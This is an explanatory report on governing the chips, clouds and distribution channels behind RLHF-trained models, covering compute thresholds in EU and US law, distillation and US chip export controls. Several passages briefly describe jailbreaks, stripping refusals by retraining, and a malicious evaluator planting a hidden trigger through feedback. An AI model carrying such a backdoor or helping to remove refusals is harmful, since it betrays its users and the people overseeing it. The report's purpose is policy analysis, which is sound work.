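# Governing the compute and infrastructure behind RLHF-trained AI, and how governments and companies cooperate against misuse

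## How RLHF-trained applications are built and run, and where misuse can be stopped

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce answers that people prefer. Developers apply it to large language models, which generate text, after a much broader initial round of training. The best-known products of the method are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, both from US companies. The trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To turn it into an application, a company needs specialised chips, data centres to house them and an interface through which people send requests. To reach anyone besides the user, the output also needs a channel such as a social network or an email service. Different companies own these things, and each owner can in principle refuse, limit or monitor what passes through. Governing the infrastructure behind AI means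 deciding how these owners may use that power and when they must use it.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, for instance to write fraudulent emails or run hundreds of fake accounts. Models can also cause harm that nobody asked for. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists such failures in models already on the market, which leaked private information, invented facts and told users what they wanted to hear. Better training is the direct remedy for invented facts, because the user does not want them either. A person bent on misuse works against the training, and after a refusal will try another wording or another model. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, also involve a failure of the model, but they count as misuse because someone causes that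 failure deliberately.

### From chip to user

Anthropic's supply chain is unusually well documented because the company had to describe it in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic rents this computing power, or compute, mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Between May and October 2026 it added deals worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX to use Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns.

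Independent developers normally rent their hardware. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips, though Google also divides its chips among other internal uses and outside cloud customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count, which misses some owners.

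The first major use of these chips is pretraining. The model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its parameters to get better at predicting the next word. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text, including vile text.

Post-training, which covers everything after that first run, turns the base model into an assistant. Casper and colleagues break RLHF into three steps:

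1. The developer samples answers from the model and asks human evaluators to judge them, most often by choosing the better of two.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgements. It gives each answer *x* a score *r*(*x*). In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%; a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices that people actually made.
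3. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's own parameters so that its answers earn a high average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the base model. Without the penalty, models often learn to produce nonsense that the reward model happens to rate highly.

Developers repeat the cycle, collecting fresh judgements as the model changes. They use the same rented chips as before, but they now also need a workforce of evaluators. Evaluators often disagree. In the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, they agreed with each other or with researchers 63% to 77% of the time. A malicious evaluator could also plant a hidden trigger in the finished model by consistently rewarding harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appeared. When Casper and colleagues wrote, it was unclear how feasible this was in practice.

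The next stage is inference, also called serving, which means running the finished model to answer requests. A user types into Claude's own app, or a business sends requests through an API (an interface for software), and the model computes its answer on chips in a cloud company's data centre. Because the cloud company's customer is Anthropic rather than the user, it may know very little about the person typing. It may not see all of Anthropic's activity either, since Anthropic has built software that spreads its workloads over different chips and clouds.

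When a developer sells its model through another company's products, it may not have operational control over the compute that runs the model, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Payment arrangements also vary. Anthropic books all the revenue from such sales, pays for the compute and gives the partner a share, whereas OpenAI before 2026 booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Anyone who wants to stop a particular user first has to find out which company is running the model for that user.

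AI developers use much of their compute for research and development rather than for serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and, by estimate, less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Epoch AI's reading of reported figures suggests that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that, even within research, most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A cloud company that sees a developer using a lot of compute therefore cannot assume that the developer is either training a new model or serving an existing one to the public.

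Asking cloud companies to police developers is further complicated by the business ties between them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, competitors, investors and customers. According to the prospectus, they could put their own compute needs first and could learn things about Anthropic's business that help them compete. A duty to inspect what a developer does would give them more such knowledge, and a duty to cut off a developer would fall on firms that have invested in it. Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on these companies through a scheme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases compute for $125.2 billion over five years. Its partners still secure the buildings and power and manage the data centres.

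Last, the output leaves the application when a user posts it on a social network, emails it or puts it on a website. From then on, it is carried by platforms and hosting companies that may have no relationship with the developer. Text is especially hard to trace. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) observes that an image file can carry a record of its origin, but raw text loses any such record when someone copies it from one file to another.

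### What RLHF leaves open

RLHF acts on the second of these stages, post-training. It changes how likely the model is to give one answer instead of another, and it works well enough to make the product useful for most users most of the time. *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Liu, 2023) cites InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, which gave more truthful and less toxic answers than its predecessor, GPT-3. But RLHF does not control who runs the model or where the text goes afterwards, and it only partly controls the answers themselves.

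One weakness of RLHF is that it improves a model's average behaviour, while someone trying to misuse the model needs to find only the cases where it behaves worst. Casper and colleagues point out that RLHF was not designed to withstand deliberate attack, and that jailbreaks had already beaten models trained with it. Many attacks require only ordinary API access. Someone who has the model's parameters, because the developer published them or they leaked, can mount stronger attacks and can also retrain the model. Goldstein and colleagues describe a researcher who further trained a publicly available language model on posts from the forum 4chan, then had it post there automatically more than 30,000 times in three days. The refusals a developer trained into a model would offer little protection against someone who can retrain it in this way.

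A deeper difficulty is that the harm often comes from how a text is used. A short, friendly post about a local election is harmless when one resident publishes it but deceptive when four hundred invented residents do, and the model receives the same request in both cases. Making models truthful would not solve the problem either, because successful influence operations, which are covert and organised attempts to shape opinion, usually build on something true. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a model that kept to the facts might be more persuasive when used by a skilled operator. Liu adds that a model trained on human preferences could help a propagandist imitate people and find the divisions in a society. Liu offers no experiment to support this speculation, but it follows naturally from the purpose of the training.

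Casper and colleagues conclude that RLHF should be one safety layer among several, each with different weaknesses. They concede that independent layers may be hard to find, since many of RLHF's faults are common to machine learning. Their governance proposals deal mainly with disclosure. A company using RLHF for high-stakes applications should tell the public or auditors how it chose and trained its evaluators, how it selected the examples they judged, what kind of feedback it collected and how it checked the quality. It should also describe how it fitted and tested the reward model, report the results of attacks by testers on the finished model, and explain how it will monitor failures after release. If publishing these details would help others copy dangerous abilities, disclosing them privately to auditors would be enough.

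This would let an outsider judge whether a company had looked for the weaknesses that misusers exploit, but it would not identify the misusers. Casper and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as controlling hardware and data, or banning the release of models that fail critical standards, as US drug approval does for drugs, but they leave the design of these policies to others.

### Liu's case for governing distribution

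Liu suggests that governing the infrastructure used to spread disinformation is perhaps the best way to limit the misuse of RLHF. Besides text, a disinformation campaign needs people to administer it, and money and technical infrastructure to spread the content. Automation may free people for that work, but it does not supply the infrastructure. Liu draws on *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 report by Ben Buchanan and colleagues, who tested GPT-3 on disinformation tasks.

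The argument depends on distribution being the bottleneck, and language models have made distribution somewhat easier. Goldstein and colleagues describe an account that automatically posts something bland from a model every few hours, so the human operator only has to log in occasionally to add the political message. Models also vary their wording, which removes one of the most common signs of a campaign, the same text copied across many accounts. But the operator still needs accounts, and the platform can close them, so Liu's reasoning holds up fairly well for influence operations.

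Governing how content is distributed does not work against every kind of misuse. A person who uses a model to write code for breaking into a company's network needs no audience or fake accounts, so there is no distribution stage to govern. This is one reason the debate has since widened from the channels that spread content, which is all Liu meant by infrastructure, to include the chips and cloud services that produce it. Goldstein and colleagues had already included hardware in their list.

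Liu warns that whoever controls the infrastructure may gain disproportionate power over how people use RLHF. Liu gives this risk one sentence and proposes no remedy. The warning applies at least as strongly to cloud providers as to social networks, because five companies hold most of the world's AI compute. Liu sees a similar tension in access to the models, because open release makes harmful uses hard to check and closed release shuts some groups out.

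Liu also calls for governments and industry to share intelligence, so that they can detect campaigns early, respond quickly and defend several platforms at once. Sharing would help because the developer has the prompts, the platform has the accounts, and an intelligence service may know who is paying for the campaign. Goldstein and colleagues similarly argue that a social media company will struggle to tell whether a campaign uses a language model unless the developer helps.

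### Four stages, four criteria

In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published the fullest early survey of these options, drawing on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts. They reason that a propagandist who wants to use a language model needs four things: an existing, capable model, access to it, a way to spread its output, and a receptive audience. Somebody can intervene at each of these four stages.

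They judge every measure by four criteria. Technical feasibility is whether anyone knows how to do it. Social feasibility is whether it is politically and legally possible, whether one actor can do it alone, and whether those who could do it have a reason to. Downside risk covers side effects such as censorship or bias, and impact is how much the measure would reduce the threat if it worked. A measure can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, removing all AI-written text from the internet would have a very high impact but is impossible, while warning people about such text is easy but achieves little.

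| Stage and example | Technical feasibility | Social feasibility | Downside risk | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model construction: governments control AI hardware | Some controls need no new technology | The US has already restricted exports to China; cloud limits could be unilateral or voluntary | Geopolitical tension; harm to legitimate business | Mostly on future models in other countries |
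| Model access: providers restrict use | Some developers already do it through APIs | Needs many providers to act together, each with a reason to defect | More power for a few providers | Useful unless comparable open models exist |
| Content dissemination: platforms and developers identify AI text together | Possible for public posts, perhaps not for encrypted channels | Needs many separate partnerships | Wrongly flagged accounts if detection is poor | Depends on how many platforms join |
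| Belief formation: media literacy campaigns | Needs no new technology | Many bodies can act alone | Less trust in genuine content | Helps against human and AI propaganda alike |

The entries are Goldstein and colleagues' judgements rather than measurements, and their reasons matter more than the labels. They note that computing hardware has many uses, so a large order might be for a language model or a climate simulation. They cite an estimate that less than 0.5% of the world's cloud capacity could train a model 200 times larger than the largest at the time. Governments are often the most effective propagandists, and they are also best able to get round a chip restriction.

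Competition weakens access restrictions. A provider that vets its customers strictly loses some of them to providers that don't, and propagandists can switch too. Restrictions still put propagandists at a disadvantage as long as the best restricted models are clearly better than the best open ones.

Platforms and developers would cooperate by comparing records. The developer stores its model's outputs, the platform sends it suspicious posts, and the developer traces any match to the user who generated the text. That user's other outputs may expose accounts that the platform had missed. Small edits to the text prevent an exact match, though not every operator will think to make them.

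Media literacy has the widest reach, but people who hear that any account might be a bot may dismiss anyone who disagrees with them, which is often what the propagandist wanted.

The framework fits influence operations, but only its first two stages apply directly to misuse that needs no audience. It also leaves out measures that act on intentions, such as norms between states or threats of retaliation. Goldstein and colleagues name the institution that could carry out each measure, but they say this doesn't mean the problem should be left to the goodwill of developers and platforms, and that new regulation may be necessary.

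## Rules triggered by the computing power used in training

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. Each has set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in the two US states. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication or one addition.

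### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other two inputs to AI, data and algorithms. People can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models, which makes all three hard to control. Compute is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to hand over. It is detectable, because a large training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is also quantifiable, so regulators can measure it. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, with very few companies designing advanced chips, manufacturing them or building the lithography machines that print their circuits.

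"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" describes three ways governments could use computing power to govern AI: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing what, for example through mandatory reports from developers and cloud companies, or an international register of chips. Allocation means steering compute towards some projects and away from others. A government might favour beneficial research, spread capacity among more countries, change the overall pace of progress or join other governments in one very large project. Enforcement means using the hardware itself to stop a forbidden training run, perhaps by limiting how many chips can connect to each other or by requiring several parties to approve a risky run. Its 19 authors disagree about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable, and some of the measures still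 need fundamental research.

Sastry and colleagues also say that monitoring compute can expose personal data and commercial or strategic secrets, and that controlling it can concentrate power, as Liu warned about infrastructure in general. They add that the controls may fail, because better algorithms and chips reduce the hardware needed for a given result, a small specialised model can be dangerous without much compute, and restrictions give people a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain.

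Their five guardrails are to leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, develop monitoring that protects privacy, use compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, periodically revisit the list of controlled technologies, and attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control. A compute threshold is one of the milder measures because it takes no chips away from anyone and, if high enough, spares small developers. Periodic review has been harder to achieve, at least in the EU.

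### Counting a training run

Developers do the counting themselves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to do it. One starts from the design of the model. For a large language model of the dense type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or part of a word), training compute *C* is roughly

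*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token: about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change afterwards.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half the American one. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in such estimates, but an error of that size would not move this model across either threshold.

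In the other method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their theoretical top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second. Assuming the chips achieved half that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run the size of Llama's would take 16,000 of these chips about eight weeks.

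Developers have to plan in advance for that much hardware, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining starts. A developer that expects to pass 10^25 floating-point operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. One that expects to stay below that threshold must keep tracking its total, including after release.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on compute figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical way to check them. Sastry and colleagues are therefore optimistic about current practice when they describe compute as easy to verify as well as measure. When a developer publishes nothing, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates are good enough for a rough list of large models, but a regulator could hardly use them to prove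 a breach, because a developer with unusually efficient methods could reach the same scores with less compute.

### How much post-training adds

The calculation for Llama covers only pretraining. In the early days of RLHF, leaving out later training made little difference. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported that RLHF for their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, the model they started from. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. RLHF therefore took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP and pretraining about 3 × 10^23, so RLHF added less than 2%.

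Reinforcement learning has since come to use far more compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, and estimates the model's post-training at roughly 10^26 FLOP. That is about 19,000 times as much as InstructGPT's RLHF, and enough to bring a model to the American threshold without counting its pretraining.

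Much of this newer reinforcement learning has little to do with human preferences. Since 2024, developers have used it heavily to train models to reason step by step, often on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The Grok 4 figure does not separate this training from RLHF, whose share may still be small. Ord adds that Grok 4 does not seem to have improved much despite this training, perhaps because reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient for frontier models. If so, a FLOP of reinforcement learning is a weaker sign of capability than a FLOP of pretraining, but every law that includes both counts them equally.

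The European Commission gives the most detailed instructions on which compute to count. To check whether a model has passed 10^25, a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly updates its parameters. This includes the reinforcement learning that updates the language model but excludes the compute used to train the reward model. The developer should also count the compute used to generate private training data with a model, including data it discards, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten counts all 100. The same reasoning seems to cover the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning.

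The count also excludes exploratory research and failed experiments. Experiments can use much of a developer's compute, so its total compute spending is a poor guide to whether any one model has crossed a threshold.

### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recounts, cloud companies also had to report on any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The federal government has since turned to a classified capability threshold under Executive Order 14409.

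The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold in force. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, which the developer must assess and reduce. The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. The test covers only models that can produce language, or images or video from text. A model that does one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count as general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

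A developer whose model is above the 10^25 threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the Act, which the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret.

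The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market at that earlier date. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning" or other material modification. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

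New York reached the same definition on its second attempt. Under its original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, a model had to pass 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to the bill on the New York State Senate's website. On 27 March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that replaced this text and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the cost test and counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and California's law also has a revenue test. A July 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, *The Frontier Act* (2026), has almost the same wording on compute.

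| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Order gave no counting rule | Revoked |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Included; reward models excluded | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Included | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Included | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
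| US Frontier Act | 10^26 | Included | Proposed |

### When somebody else modifies the model

These counting rules cover a developer that keeps training its own model. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and train it further, which matters at least as much for misuse.

Under the EU's one-third rule, an outsider who modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties of its own. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the outsider neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes passing the one-third mark as exceptional, and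 according to the guidelines, few modifications currently do.

Repeating all of InstructGPT's RLHF would take less than 2% of the original compute, and removing a model's refusals generally takes much less training than that. The rule will therefore rarely apply to the modification that matters most for misuse. The Commission treats one-third as an indicative figure, however, and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing refusals does so, but the person who removed them would have no simple numerical threshold for determining whether they had taken on any duties.

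The American definitions appear to exclude altogether outsiders who adjust a model someone else trained. California and New York both define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The compute from the original training run counts towards the model's total, but on a plain reading, a person who downloads the model and adjusts it with little compute has not used the compute from the original run.

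Some proposals for international agreements treat post-training separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed agreements, four of which give thresholds. Those four would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and one would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. InstructGPT's RLHF used about one-nineteenth of that post-training limit, while Grok 4's post-training used a thousand times the limit. Even a cap this strict would not stop someone from removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

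### More efficient algorithms and a growing number of models

A fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute for the same capability. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^25 in four years, which is below the EU threshold.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used in frontier training runs doubles about every six months, or grows tenfold in around 20 months. A threshold that once covered only a few leading developers soon also covers the companies following them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds.

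Raising the threshold shortens the list but worsens the efficiency problem, since it also exempts more models that reached high capability with little training compute. The EU has been debating this since at least the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, one of Sastry's co-authors, supported a revision. The Commission can change the figure on its own. In April 2026, it had still not committed to doing so, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi, 2026). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force in September.

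### Buying capability after training

A developer can also make a model more capable by spending more on inference, which means letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times before it answers. Training thresholds do not register any of this. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests an admittedly imperfect measure that includes both kinds of compute, a weighted sum of their logarithms:

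capability ≈ *a* log *T* + *b* log *I*

where *T* is training compute, *I* is inference compute, and *a* and *b* are weights. Under this formula, using ten times as much inference has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 10^(*b*/*a*). Ord cites research that found a tenfold increase in inference to be worth a threefold to tenfold increase in pretraining, which would put *b*/*a* between about 0.5 and 1. Ord's own example falls inside that range. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference might perform like one trained with 10^27. It would be a tenth of the way to the EU threshold, while its equal would be ten times over the American one.

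Performance often stops improving after inference compute grows by a few orders of magnitude, and delaying that plateau takes research and engineering. Developers have had some success at this. OpenAI's o3, for example, could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Users also have to pay for the extra inference on every task, which matters to a company serving millions of customers but much less to someone who wants a few very good answers. Ord gives the example of a person seeking information on how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, and expects inference scaling to bring more models up to the level such a person needs.

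Ansari criticises the EU, the former US order and Britain's emerging rules for not addressing inference. This is true of their thresholds, since no amount of inference will push a model over them. The criticism applies less to what the EU requires once a model is subject to its rules because, as Ord notes, the code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to take inference compute into account.

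### Distillation

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, also weakens the link between capability and training compute. The smaller model gains abilities that were developed in someone else's training run. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the original model need not count towards the new model's total.

Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens of training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this requires roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model of 8 billion parameters on that text takes another 5 × 10^22. Even if the developer counts both, the total is less than a tenth of the EU threshold and about one forty-fourth of the compute Meta used to pretrain the 405B model. The small model would not match the larger one in everything, but regulators could not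 tell from its reported compute how close it came.

New York's original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a law firm's summary. The definition in the amended act has no such clause. The $5 million threshold would have missed cheaper copies, but it would have covered a serious commercial effort.

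Other ways to stay under a threshold are easier to block. Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding a model, and scaling up inference. The Commission tells developers who merge models or start from existing parameters to include the compute used to produce those parameters, which covers much of the reuse, but the total still excludes inference compute.

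### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these objections but reply that regulators would use thresholds only to choose which developers to examine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats compute as a proxy that can trigger an audit or a risk assessment, even before training starts, while leaving everyone below the threshold alone. According to the paper, only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise calls useful thresholds pragmatic compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Ansari and Ord both criticize relying on training compute alone, but neither would abandon it. The most capable models are still likely to be those trained with a lot of compute, and heavily trained models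 benefit from extra inference too.

The reply is convincing about models that the filter catches unnecessarily, because their developers have some paperwork to do and, in the EU, can ask to be taken off the list. The small number of companies involved is a good argument for a threshold of 10^26 but a weaker one for 10^25, given the forecasts.

The defence of compute thresholds as a first filter is less convincing for dangerous models that fall below them, because nobody looks at those models again unless the law provides another way to identify them. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model for its capabilities however little compute its developer used. The defence is therefore stronger for the EU's AI Act than for California's SB 53, since, as Ord points out, regulators could move towards capability tests under the AI Act but not under SB 53.

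Ord considers adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy use of inference. This would cover some of the models that the higher threshold misses, but regulators would have to judge the purpose of a model's post-training and would lose the clear cutoff that made compute attractive. Testing capabilities directly avoids relying on compute as a proxy, provided the testers allow the model plenty of inference. However, testing takes far more work than calculating training compute, and someone still has to decide which models to test.

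### What compute cannot show about alignment

Even with these repairs, training compute would not measure whether a model is well aligned. Two developers could start from the same base model and run the same reinforcement learning algorithm for the same number of steps, with one rewarding the model for refusing to write malicious code and the other rewarding it for writing that code well. Both would report the same number of FLOP. The number would also stay the same if a malicious evaluator, of the kind Casper and colleagues worried about, planted a hidden trigger through the feedback.

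More post-training compute is not evidence of better alignment, because most of it may have gone into training on mathematics or programming. The amount also doesn't indicate how well the evaluators did their work or how the model responds to a determined attacker.

A developer that wants its model off the systemic-risk list may argue to the Commission that the model is less capable than the leading ones, but not that its safeguards make it safe. Safeguards are considered later, as part of the developer's duty to reduce the risk. Compute spent on evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, does not count toward the training total, so the reported figure does not reflect how much a developer tested its model.

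## Export controls on AI chips and on renting them abroad

US export controls determine who outside the United States may have AI chips, whereas compute thresholds impose duties on developers that already have the chips they need. The controls mainly target China, and since 19 November 2026 they have also covered large-scale renting from data centres in other countries.

### How a chip licence works

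The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. A company classifies a chip before shipping it. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's theoretical top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

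The company then checks where the chip is going, who will use it and for what. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, the company applies to the Bureau, which follows a published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. A company may need a licence to export a chip from the United States, reexport it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. The Bureau's authority extends to chips made in Taiwan because US law also covers foreign products that depend on American technology, as practically all advanced chips do.

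### From the 2022 controls to the 2026 rule

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration blocked Nvidia, AMD and other US designers from selling their best AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, called the step a landmark in US–China relations. The limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats this as a misjudgement, since manufacturers could understate that speed or make it adjustable after sale. Chinese developers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed test.

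Other companies rented chips instead of buying them. iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company on a US blacklist, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Renting was generally legal. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

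In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips, with different treatment for different groups of countries. The rule also covered the weights (parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. An exception for small purchases would have let each buyer receive chips totalling up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

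Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and US partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, which took eighteen months.

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its controls on chip sales to China. It moved chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review when a company exports them from the United States to China. The presumption of denial remained for Chinese-headquartered companies' sites elsewhere, according to the Federal Register (2026). A Beijing company could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s approved for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia.

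Renting became a political issue in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that came close to the best closed American models in several evaluations. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand and had distilled Anthropic's leading model on a large scale (Wallstreetcn [华尔街见闻], *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*). By August the Bureau was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented chips they could not buy (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

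### What the November 2026 rule requires

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applied at once and the public could comment only afterwards, until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

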